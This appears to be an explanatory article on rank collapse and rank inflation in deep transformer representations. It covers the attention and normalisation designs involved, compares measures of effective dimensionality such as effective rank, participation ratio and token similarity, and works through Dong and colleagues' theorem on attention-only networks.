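# Rank collapse and rank inflation in deep transformer representations

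## What does it mean for a transformer's representations to lose or gain dimensions?

A transformer is a neural network that represents text, images or other data as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and changes those vectors through a series of layers. The length of each vector, called the width of the model, limits how many independent directions the vectors can vary in. The vectors at a given layer often vary in far fewer. Rank collapse is a large fall in the number of directions in use, and rank inflation is a rise in that number. Both can happen between one layer and the next, or over the course of training.

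### The parts of a transformer layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and its base model used vectors with 512 entries. The vectors for a sequence of $n$ tokens form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, where the width $d$ is the number of entries in each vector.

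Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block computes an update, which the network adds to the token's existing vector instead of overwriting it. A skip connection carries the block's input unchanged to this addition. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every block adds its output. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a university research group, trace this idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

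**Attention.** The attention block multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the key length, and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The block then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so what a token receives is a weighted average over tokens. With the weights in an $n \times n$ matrix $P$ and the value and output matrices folded into a single matrix $W$, one attention head computes

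$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = PXW.$$

Each row of $P$ sums to one. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the weight on all later tokens to zero, so the third token averages over only the first three. In practice, a block runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original base model) and combines their outputs. Averaging tends to make token representations more alike, which is why attention is one of the main suspected causes of rank collapse.

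**The feed-forward block.** For a single token vector $x$, leaving out bias terms, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the vector, from 512 entries to 2,048 in the original base model. The activation function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately, and $W_{\text{down}}$ contracts the result to the original width. Without the activation function the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and the expansion would serve no purpose. Three activation functions recur in the research on rank:

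| Function | Formula | Output at −3 | Output at −1 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | −0.004 | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| SiLU | $x / (1 + e^{-x})$ | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.73 |

ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed GELU as a smooth alternative. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Large positive inputs therefore pass almost unchanged, large negative ones give outputs near zero, and mildly negative ones give small negative outputs. SiLU, also called Swish, has a similar shape but uses the logistic function in place of $\Phi$, so its output approaches zero more slowly as the input becomes more negative.

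Many newer models use a gated feed-forward block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, among them SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The third matrix costs extra parameters, so Shazeer cut the expanded width by a third to keep the comparison fair. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all took up SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. Experiments on rank still often use GPT-2, an older design with GELU, and a result for GELU does not automatically carry over to a gated block.

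**Normalisation.** The entries of a vector can grow or shrink as it passes through many blocks, and normalisation brings them back to a standard scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $s$. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper substitute, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

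$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{s} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i} h_i^2}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors whose entries start at one and zero, respectively. Both operations act on each token's vector independently of the others.

The place of the normalisation relative to the skip connection turns out to matter a great deal for rank. Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after block $\ell$, and let $f_\ell$ be the block itself, either attention or feed-forward. (An attention block also reads the vectors of other tokens, which the notation leaves out.) The two standard arrangements are

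$$\text{Post-Norm:}\quad h_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$\text{Pre-Norm:}\quad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

In Post-Norm, the arrangement of the original transformer, the residual stream itself goes through a normalisation after every addition. In Pre-Norm only the copy that enters the block does. Writing out the Pre-Norm recursion from the first block to the last shows the difference:

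$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} f_\ell\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

In a Pre-Norm network, the final vector is the unchanged starting vector plus one term from each block. This sum can keep growing, so the network normalises it once more just before making a prediction. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) includes this step in its side-by-side description of the two designs. Pre-Norm is now the usual choice because it needs less careful tuning of the learning rate. Work on Post-Norm continues, and *KiteNorm* (2026) proposes a way to keep it stable at scale.

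### Exact rank and why it is of little use

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span. For example, the coordinates of a hundred points in three-dimensional space form the rows of a $100 \times 3$ matrix. If every point lies on one line through the origin, such as the line through $(1, 2, 2)$, then every row is a multiple of the same vector and the rank is one. If each point then moves a thousandth of a unit off the line in a random direction, a plot of the points looks the same, but the rank rises to three, the highest possible value.

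Exact rank counts a direction in full whether the points extend a hundred units along it or a thousandth of a unit. The vectors inside a working network nearly always vary at least slightly in every direction, so their exact rank is usually at or near its maximum and hardly helps distinguish a network that uses its whole width from one that uses a small fraction of it. Researchers therefore use measures of effective dimensionality, which weight each direction by how much of the data's size or variation lies along it. For points scattered slightly around a line, such a measure is very close to one.

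The "rank" in "rank collapse" and "rank inflation" usually means effective dimensionality. Exact rank appears mostly in theorems, as a limit that a network approaches with depth.

Papers use different terms for these changes. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) lists "token uniformity" and "oversmoothing" as synonyms for rank collapse. Inflation is commonly called variance reinjection, expansion, recovery or rank growth. "Variance reinjection" comes from *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), which uses it for the change measured from just before to just after the activation function in a feed-forward block. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) calls a similar rise across a nonlinear layer "rank gain". "Recovery" can also refer to a change during training, as in *Force without transmission* (2026), where a network has recovered when its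 rank collapses and then climbs back to half its healthy value. That recovery takes many training steps, whereas reinjection happens within a single pass through the network, so evidence for one doesn't show that the other occurs.

### Three objects whose rank can change

Saying that "the rank collapses" without specifying the matrix is incomplete, because papers use much the same language for three different matrices.

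When the matrix $X$ has one row per token of a single text, collapse means that the token vectors become nearly identical. The vectors for "river" and "the" in the same sentence, for example, no longer differ in any useful way. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved a result of this type for networks made of attention alone. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracks this kind of collapse using token similarity, which reaches 1 when all tokens of a sequence are identical.

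The rows of the matrix can be **vectors pooled over many inputs**, such as texts or images. Jha and Reagen put every token of a training batch into one matrix, deliberately discarding token order, and treat each token as an independent sample. If the pooled matrix collapses, the network places all its inputs along a few directions, however much the inputs differ.

The **input-output Jacobian** is the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input. Entry $(i, j)$ is the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes with input coordinate $j$. The Jacobian's rank is the number of independent directions in which a tiny change to the input changes the output. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a product of matrices, one per block, so its exact rank cannot exceed the rank of any of them. Training sends error signals backwards through the transpose of the Jacobian, so the gradient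 also loses any direction the Jacobian has lost. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) measures the Jacobian in networks of feed-forward blocks, mostly before training.

The rank of each sequence can collapse while the rank of the pooled matrix stays high. Suppose a model of width 512 reads 100 texts of 50 tokens each, and within each text all 50 token vectors shrink to a single vector. If the 100 resulting vectors are linearly independent, every sequence has rank one and a token similarity of exactly 1, while the pooled matrix of 5,000 rows has rank 100. The pooled rank alone would not reveal that the model had lost all distinctions between tokens in the same text. The reverse cannot happen with exact rank, because each sequence's rows are a subset of the pooled rows and so cannot have a higher rank.

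The Jacobian's rank can be higher or lower than the dimensionality of the pooled matrix. Suppose a network adds the same very large vector to every input. Its outputs all point in almost the same direction, so a measure applied to the raw vectors gives a dimensionality near one. The Jacobian, however, is the identity matrix and has full rank, because the added constant disappears on differentiation. Subtracting the mean vector first, as Jha and Reagen do, also removes the constant, so the dimensionality found for the same pooled matrix can depend on the measure. Now suppose a network keeps the largest entry of its input and sets the rest to zero. Around any particular input, only one output coordinate responds to small changes, so the Jacobian has rank one. Across many inputs, the largest entry appears in different positions, and the outputs together span every direction.

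Papers sometimes define collapse for one object and measure another. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) describes rank collapse as the representations of different inputs growing alike, but its supporting measurement compares tokens within one sequence. *Integral Transformer* (2025) defines the term as a gradual decrease, with depth, in the effective rank of layer representations, but reports the rank of attention score matrices. *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration* (2026) finds that effective rank grows with depth in three models while staying far below the width. It measures normalised token vectors, so the attention matrix ranks in *Integral Transformer* neither confirm nor refute its finding.

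### Why researchers care

The most immediate reason is that some collapsed networks do not learn. Everett trained networks of many depths and initial weight scales on CIFAR-10, a small image-classification benchmark. Accuracy dropped towards 10%, the level expected from guessing, when the Jacobian's initial effective rank had fallen to 1–2% of the width. CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so the experiment mainly separates networks that train from networks that do not. Wang and colleagues trained 48-layer Post-Norm language models, and the loss of the collapsed runs stayed near that of a predictor that uses only overall token frequencies. When every position carries the same vector, the network has to make the same prediction everywhere, and the best it can do is predict those frequencies.

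Rank also bears on how fully a network uses its width and depth. A model whose vectors have thousands of entries but vary along only a few dozen directions may gain little from its width. But a high rank may accompany wasted depth, because a block that does almost nothing also destroys almost no rank. Everett argues that Pre-Norm networks preserve the rank of their Jacobian partly through such blocks, and points to trained language models from which individual deep layers can be removed with little loss of performance.

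Finally, effective dimensionality could help researchers monitor training. They can measure it from the vectors a network computes for a batch of inputs, without labelled test questions. Jha and Reagen log the spectra of feed-forward layers during training in models of 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and report that these spectra correlate with how well the finished models generalise.

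## How is effective dimensionality measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Nearly every measure of effective dimensionality starts from the spectrum of a matrix. Take a representation matrix $X$ with $N$ rows, one per token or input. Find the direction along which the rows are largest overall, then the largest direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The singular value $s_i$ is the square root of the sum of the rows' squared coordinates along direction $i$. If the rows average to zero, the variance along that direction is

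$$\lambda_i = \frac{s_i^2}{N-1},$$

and these variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Singular values therefore behave like standard deviations. A direction with 100 times the variance of another has only 10 times its singular value, and this squaring accounts for some of the largest gaps between published figures.

Del Giudice (2020) explains effective dimensionality as an equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal variance. A spectrum with an effective dimensionality of 20 is as spread out as 20 such directions, but each measure defines "spread out" differently.

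### Measures that count directions

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank for signal processing that could take fractional values, because standard numerical methods cannot minimise a whole number. Their formula divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and takes the exponential:

$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

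Entropy measures how even the shares are. It is zero when one direction has the entire share and $\ln k$ when $k$ directions have equal shares, so taking the exponential gives a count of directions. The effective rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and it doesn't change if the matrix is rescaled or rotated. Roy and Vetterli give the example of a correlation matrix for four variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation $\rho$ and opposite variables have correlation $\rho^2$. The exact rank is 4 for $0 \le \rho < 1$, but the effective rank falls from 4 at $\rho = 0$ to about 1.5 at $\rho = 0.9$.

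*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applied the formula, which it called RankMe, to the outputs of image networks. It also tested a simpler measure, the number of singular values above a tiny cut-off. The two had a correlation of 0.99 across the networks, but they could still disagree. When the researchers switched from the training images to a different dataset, RankMe dropped by around half while the simple count hardly changed. They attribute this to some features being rarer in the new images, which shrinks the corresponding singular values without bringing them to zero.

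The effective rank formula can be applied to any matrix, so one can use either the representation matrix, where the shares $p_i$ are shares of the singular values, or the covariance matrix, where they are shares of variance, $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. Both versions are valid. Roy and Vetterli define effective rank through singular values but illustrate it with a covariance matrix. They also show that, for random vectors, effective rank is the average number of significant coefficients per vector when one approximates products of many such vectors. In that result, the numbers in the formula are variances, so for data it fits the covariance version better.

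The name RankMe now refers to two different measures. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes it from covariance eigenvalues, while *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) uses singular values, as Garrido and colleagues did. Both studies include Pythia, a family of openly released language models with many saved training checkpoints. Readers can compare the shapes of the two studies' RankMe curves over training, but not their levels.

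Jha and Reagen report a third variant, spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version. Its maximum for $D$ directions is $\ln D$, and a small change in it can correspond to a large change in the number of directions. For example, an increase of 0.7 means the effective rank has roughly doubled.

The participation ratio uses squares in place of logarithms:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

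The participation ratio is $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the variance. The sum is the probability of picking the same direction twice in two independent draws, if each direction is picked with probability $q_i$. When $k$ directions share the variance equally, this probability is $1/k$, so the participation ratio is $k$.

Stable rank, which Everett uses alongside effective rank, depends only on the largest share:

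$$\mathrm{st}(A) = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}.$$

For any matrix, these measures have the same order, from lowest to highest: stable rank, participation ratio, effective rank from eigenvalues, effective rank from singular values, and exact rank. They are equal when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Otherwise, measures later in the order give more weight to directions with small singular values. The participation ratio cannot exceed the square of the stable rank, but the effective rank has no such limit.

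All of these measures count straight directions, and a curved surface can extend along more of them than it has degrees of freedom. In Garrido and colleagues' image networks, a 2,048-entry vector passed through further nonlinear layers, and some of the outputs had a RankMe above 2,048. The extra layers had bent the surface without adding dimensions to it, so the researchers capped the values at 2,048.

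### Measures of shape and similarity

Some studies describe how quickly the spectrum falls off. They fit a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ when both axes are logarithmic. A flat spectrum has $\alpha = 0$, and a larger exponent means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the spectra of many networks roughly follow such a law, often with $\alpha$ near 1. Li and colleagues report the exponent next to RankMe and point out that, unlike RankMe, it does not change with the width of the model. For a spectrum with $\alpha$ exactly 1, the participation ratio is about 16 with 100 directions and about 34 with 1,000.

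The exponent is only informative if the spectrum is close to a power law. Garrido and colleagues found that a power law fit networks with healthy spectra well but fit collapsed networks poorly, missing even the plateau formed by the largest singular values. This limits the exponent's usefulness for studying collapse.

Eigenvalue early enrichment measures how top-heavy a spectrum is. Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler (2022), in *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces*, sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and plot the cumulative share of variance, $S_k$, held by the top $k$ directions. For a perfectly even spectrum the plot is the straight line $k/D$. The score is the area between the curve and this line, divided by the largest area possible. In the form that Jha and Reagen use,

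$$\mathrm{EEE} = \frac{2}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\Big(S_k - \frac{k}{D}\Big).$$

A higher score means that variance is concentrated in fewer directions, so this scale runs opposite to the counts above. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the score is $1 - k/D$. Marbut and colleagues also tried the ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest, but that ratio is zero if even one direction has no variance, so it can't distinguish that case from one in which nearly all directions have none.

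Jha and Reagen also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two lists of shares, to compare the spectra before and after an activation function. It is zero when the two sorted spectra have the same shape and grows as they differ. It does not show whether the dimensionality went up or down, and it is zero if the activation function only rotates the data.

Token similarity, which Wang and colleagues use, needs no spectrum. For a sequence of $n$ token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$,

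$$t_{\mathrm{sim}} = \frac{n\,\lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}.$$

Token similarity $t_{\mathrm{sim}}$ is 1 when all $n$ tokens are identical and $1/n$ when they are mutually perpendicular and have equal length. When all tokens have the same length, as they do after RMSNorm without learned scales, the average cosine similarity between different tokens is $(n\,t_{\mathrm{sim}} - 1)/(n-1)$.

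Marbut and colleagues tested average cosine similarity on artificial data and found it unreliable. In 100 dimensions, clusters arranged symmetrically around the origin scored 0.0007, the same as points that filled a ball evenly. Token similarity has the same weakness. If half the tokens in a sequence equal a vector $v$ and the other half equal $-v$, their mean and token similarity are both zero, even though all the tokens lie on one line. So while a value near 1 shows that the tokens have collapsed to a single vector, a low value can still come from tokens that use few directions.

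### A worked example with 100 directions

Suppose the rows of a matrix have variance 99 along one direction and variance 1 along each of 99 others. The total variance is 198, so the first direction accounts for half of it.

- Stable rank is the total divided by the largest: $198/99 = 2$.
- The participation ratio is $198^2 / (99^2 + 99) = 39{,}204/9{,}900 \approx 3.96$.
- For the effective rank from eigenvalues, the shares are $1/2$ once and $1/198$ ninety-nine times. The entropy is $\tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 198 \approx 2.99$, and its exponential is about 19.9.
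- For the effective rank from singular values, the large direction has the value $\sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$ and each of the others has 1. The large direction's share is now only 9%, the entropy is about 4.48, and the result is about 88.3.

Eigenvalue early enrichment is 0.49, about the same as for a spectrum in which 51 of 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none. The power law fits badly. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 100 points gives an exponent of about 0.2 and predicts a largest variance of about 2, but the true value is 99.

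The table below compares this spectrum with two others. The middle column leaves out the large direction. In the last column, ten directions have equal variance and the other ninety have none.

| Measure | One direction of 99, ninety-nine of 1 | Large direction removed | Ten equal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 99 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 99 | 10 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 19.9 | 99 | 10 |
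| Effective rank, singular values | 88.3 | 99 | 10 |
| Eigenvalue early enrichment | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The measures can disagree about the direction of a change as well as its size. If training turned the first spectrum into the last, the participation ratio would rise from 4 to 10, suggesting inflation. Effective rank would fall from 20 to 10, or from 88 to 10, suggesting collapse. Both descriptions would be correct, because the network would have lost its one dominant direction and ninety minor ones. Which change matters depends on whether later layers use the minor directions, which can't be determined from the spectrum alone.

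### Centring

The middle column of the table also shows what centring can do. Centring means subtracting the average row from every row before computing the spectrum. Suppose the large direction in the example is a vector common to all the rows, with squared length 99, and the rows differ only along the other 99 directions. (For an uncentred matrix, "variance" here means the average squared coordinate.) Subtracting the mean removes the large direction, and all four counts rise to 99. If the rows are the tokens of one sequence, token similarity falls from 0.5 to 0.

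Suppose instead that the large direction separates two kinds of row, with half at $+\sqrt{99}$ along it and half at $-\sqrt{99}$. The mean is already zero, so centring changes nothing and the counts stay at 2, 4, 20 and 88. Comparing centred and uncentred results therefore helps to distinguish a constant offset from a real difference between inputs.

Papers differ on whether to centre the features before measuring their dimensionality. Jha and Reagen subtract the mean, and Li and colleagues write their covariance formula for features they assume are centred. Neither the RankMe formula of Garrido and colleagues nor the version in Billa has a centring step. Whether to centre depends on the question. A constant vector carries no information about the input, which is a reason to remove it. But when the question is whether tokens are becoming identical, centring would hide the effect by removing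 the vector they have in common.

### Sample size and the choice of inputs

A matrix with $N$ rows has rank at most $N$, or $N-1$ after centring. If each prompt supplies one vector, 16 prompts cannot show more than 16 dimensions, however many the model uses. Billa's test sets for Pythia range from 16 prompts for in-context learning to 200 for arithmetic and for general text. The general-text set reaches a RankMe of 520 on the largest model, which is possible only if each of its 200 sequences supplies several vectors.

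A sample can be too small even when it has many more points than dimensions. For independent, normally distributed data with equal variance in $D$ directions, the participation ratio of a sample of $N$ points is about $ND/(N+D)$. With 1,000 directions, 200 samples give about 167, 1,000 give 500, and 10,000 give only about 909. The shortfall depends on the measure and the data. For image networks with 2,048 output dimensions, Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images were enough to reach 95% of the final RankMe, and they used 25,600 to be safe. The simple count of singular values above a cut-off stabilized with fewer images.

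Measured dimensionality also depends on the content of the inputs. In Billa's smaller Pythia models, general text has the highest RankMe of the seven test sets and arithmetic the lowest, although both sets have 200 entries. This is probably because the arithmetic prompts all follow one template. A difference between two sets therefore reflects the prompts as much as the model. Following a single set through training avoids this problem because the prompts stay fixed. Li and colleagues found that their measurements rose and fell in the same pattern over training when they varied the number of texts, the length of the texts and the dataset.

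### Which tokens to include

Li and colleagues use only the last token's vector from each text. The model predicts the next token from that vector, and under a causal mask only the last token can draw on the whole text. However, a matrix of these vectors cannot be used to detect collapse within individual texts. Jha and Reagen include all tokens, which combines differences within texts and differences between texts into one number.

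When the matrix includes all tokens, the first token of each text can dominate the result, because in many trained language models its vector contains a massive activation, which is an extremely large value. Suppose ten texts have 100 tokens each, the ten first tokens have nearly the same vector, of length 100, and every other token has a vector of length 1. The first tokens contribute $10 \times 100^2 = 100{,}000$ to the total squared length, while the other 990 tokens contribute 990. One direction then holds about 99% of the total, and the stable rank is about 1.01.

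Centring does not help here because the first tokens are only 1% of the rows. The mean contains only a hundredth of their vector, so subtracting it removes about 1% of the variance along their direction. Researchers can instead leave out the first token, or scale every vector to the same length before computing the spectrum, which cuts the ten first tokens' share of the total from 99% to 1%. A report of very low dimensionality in a trained language model is hard to interpret unless it states how the researchers treated these tokens.

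### Dividing by the width

An effective rank of 100 is high for a model of width 128 and low for one of width 4,096, so Everett divides the effective rank by the width. The result is 1 when all singular values are equal. In the feed-forward block, the vectors around the activation function have the expanded width, so the divisor there should be the expanded width. In a model of width 768 with a fourfold expansion, the maximum effective rank of these vectors is 3,072.

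Dividing by width does not make models of different widths fully comparable. In the worked example, half the variance lies in one direction and the rest is spread evenly over the others. If the number of directions grows from 100 to 4,096, the effective rank from eigenvalues rises from 20 to 128 but falls from 20% to 3% of the width. The effective rank from singular values rises from 88 to about 3,900, or from 88% to 95% of the width. Stable rank stays at 2 and the participation ratio at about 4. A claim that wider models use a smaller share of their width could therefore depend entirely on which formula is used.

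### Which study measures what

The table lists the main choices in six studies. It gives no centring where the formula has no centring step or, for the Jacobian, where there is no set of samples to average.

| Study | Networks | Object | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Post-Norm language models, before and during training | Tokens of one sequence | Token similarity |
| Everett | Networks of feed-forward blocks, mostly untrained | Input-output Jacobian; residual stream | Effective rank from singular values, divided by width; stable rank |
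| Jha and Reagen | Language models during training | Feed-forward vectors before and after activation, all tokens, centred | Spectral entropy, participation ratio, eigenvalue early enrichment |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo and Pythia language models during training | Last token of 15,000 texts, mainly last layer, assumed centred | RankMe from eigenvalues; power-law exponent |
| Billa | Small transformers and Pythia during training | Mainly last layer, 16 to 200 prompts per task | RankMe from singular values |
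| Garrido and colleagues | Trained image networks | Outputs for 25,600 images | RankMe from singular values |

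## Why does attention on its own make all tokens alike?

Different weighted averages of the same vectors lie closer together than the vectors themselves, so repeated averaging in attention blocks draws the tokens towards a single point. With fixed weights, the differences between tokens would shrink by a steady factor, such as one half per layer. Dong and colleagues proved that attention can shrink them much faster, because its weights depend on the tokens it averages.

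### The theorem for attention-only networks

The theorem applies to networks of attention blocks with no skip connections, no feed-forward blocks and no causal mask. It follows the residual, which is what remains of the representation matrix after subtracting the one vector that best fits every row:

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the residual is unrelated to the residual stream. The residual is zero exactly when all tokens are identical. If size means the sum of squared entries, the best-fitting vector is the mean, and token similarity is one minus the residual's share of the total size. Dong and colleagues instead measure size as the square root of the product of the largest absolute row sum and the largest absolute column sum, because this suits their proof.

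For one layer with $H$ heads and keys of length $d_k$, they show that

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_{\text{new}}) \rVert \le a\,\lVert \mathrm{res}(X) \rVert^3, \qquad a = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $\beta$ is an upper limit on the combined size of each head's weight matrices.

The cube appears when the tokens are written as a common vector plus a residual $R$. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so averaging leaves the common vector the same for every token, and only the averaged residuals can differ. These differ only if the tokens' attention weights differ. In the attention scores, the terms that involve the common vector either shift all of one token's scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output, or add the same list of numbers to every token's scores. The only remaining term contains $R$ twice. When $R$ is small, the attention weights therefore differ between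 tokens by order $R^2$, and applying them to $R$ gives differences of order $R^3$.

Over $L$ layers the bounds combine into

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_L) \rVert \le a^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_0) \rVert^{3^L}.$$

With $a = 1$ and a starting residual of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. A network that halved the residual at each layer would need 26 layers to reach that last value. The decay is doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth.

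A network with two tokens shows the same behaviour exactly. Let each vector have a single entry, $r$ for one token and $-r$ for the other, and set all weights to one. Each token scores $r^2$ with itself and $-r^2$ with the other, so softmax attention changes the entries to $\pm r\tanh(r^2)$. If $r$ starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.12, 0.0018 and 0.000000006 over three layers.

Starting from 2, however, the entry falls only to 1.9987, because each token puts 99.97% of its attention weight on itself and hardly averages with the others. The entry would take about a hundred layers to drop below 1. This is consistent with the theorem, since the bound shrinks with depth only if $\sqrt{a}\,\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_0) \rVert$ is below one. Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the range where their bound guarantees it, but fast collapse depends on fairly even attention weights.

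The proof also assumes that every token attends to every other. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues proved without this assumption that tokens converge to a common vector, even under a causal mask or a sliding window that limits each token's attention to its neighbours. Their proof requires only that information from one particular token can reach every other token, directly or over several layers. Under a causal mask, this is the first token, which attends only to itself. They guarantee exponential convergence instead of doubly exponential, and the guaranteed rate is slower when information needs more layers to spread.

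### Paths through the network

Multiple heads do not prevent the collapse. Dong and colleagues expand the output of an attention-only network into a sum over paths, where each path goes through one head in every layer:

$$X_L = \sum_{\text{paths}} P_{\text{path}}\,X\,W_{\text{path}} + \mathbf{1}b^\top.$$

$P_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the attention matrices along the path, $W_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the value and output matrices, and the last term collects the biases, which are the same for every token. There are $H^L$ paths. Adding layers multiplies their number, but the differences between tokens in each path's output shrink doubly exponentially with depth, so the differences in the sum shrink toward zero too.

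Skip connections let a path bypass a layer. In a network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths go through exactly $l$ heads. One path goes through no heads and carries the input unchanged. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are about 23 trillion paths, and only 145 go through at most one head. Dong and colleagues hypothesise that the short paths keep the tokens distinct. They prove that some choices of weights preserve the residual at any depth, but their example sets all value weights to zero, so attention does nothing. They leave open the problem of finding a useful lower bound for realistic weights.

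To test the hypothesis, they trained small six-layer transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points. They then computed predictions using only randomly chosen paths of a single length. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing. However, the models were trained with all paths active, so the long paths never had to work in isolation.

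Dong and colleagues also measured the residual in BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019. They ran each model on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, each 128 tokens long, both before and after training, and divided the residual by the size of the whole representation. Without this division, the residual would also shrink if the network scaled down every vector. With skip connections removed, the tokens in all three models collapsed within a few layers.

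Keeping the feed-forward blocks did not appear to slow the collapse, which seems to contradict the theory. A feed-forward block applies the same function to every token, so it can't separate identical tokens, but it can enlarge small differences between tokens. The largest factor by which it does so multiplies $a$ in the bound. Dong and colleagues caution that removing skip connections from a trained network gives its feed-forward blocks inputs unlike those in training, and they expect that retraining would slow the collapse. The experiment shows that these models depend on their skip connections, but not how a network trained without them would behave.

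### Why collapsed tokens stop attention from learning

When all tokens are identical, their keys are identical too. Changing a query then shifts all of its scores by the same amount, so softmax returns the same weights as before. Even if the weights changed, the weighted average of identical value vectors would stay the same. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) proved that the gradients of the query and key weights are zero under full collapse. Their proof assumes uniform attention, in which every weight is $1/n$. They show that randomly initialised attention approaches this as the key dimension grows.

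Partial collapse weakens some gradients as well. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two tokens of a sequence, where 1 means perfect alignment. (*KiteNorm* uses the same quantity and finds that other measures of rank collapse behave similarly in practice.) For normally distributed tokens, Noci and colleagues find that the size of the query gradient is proportional to $1-\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.9 it is a tenth of what it would be for uncorrelated tokens. The gradient of the value weights grows with $\rho$ instead. An optimiser with one step size for all weights will therefore tend to move the queries and keys too little or the values too much. Noci and colleagues suggest this is one reason transformers usually need Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight.

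Noci and colleagues also show that skip connections alone don't prevent tokens from aligning in very deep networks. Suppose the network multiplies each block's output by a constant $\alpha$ before adding it to the residual stream. With uniform attention, an attention block adds the same vector to every token. On average, this multiplies the squared size of the component that all tokens share by $1+\alpha^2$ and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. In their simplified model, which has linear activations and no normalisation, the feed-forward blocks enlarge the shared component and the differences by the same factor.

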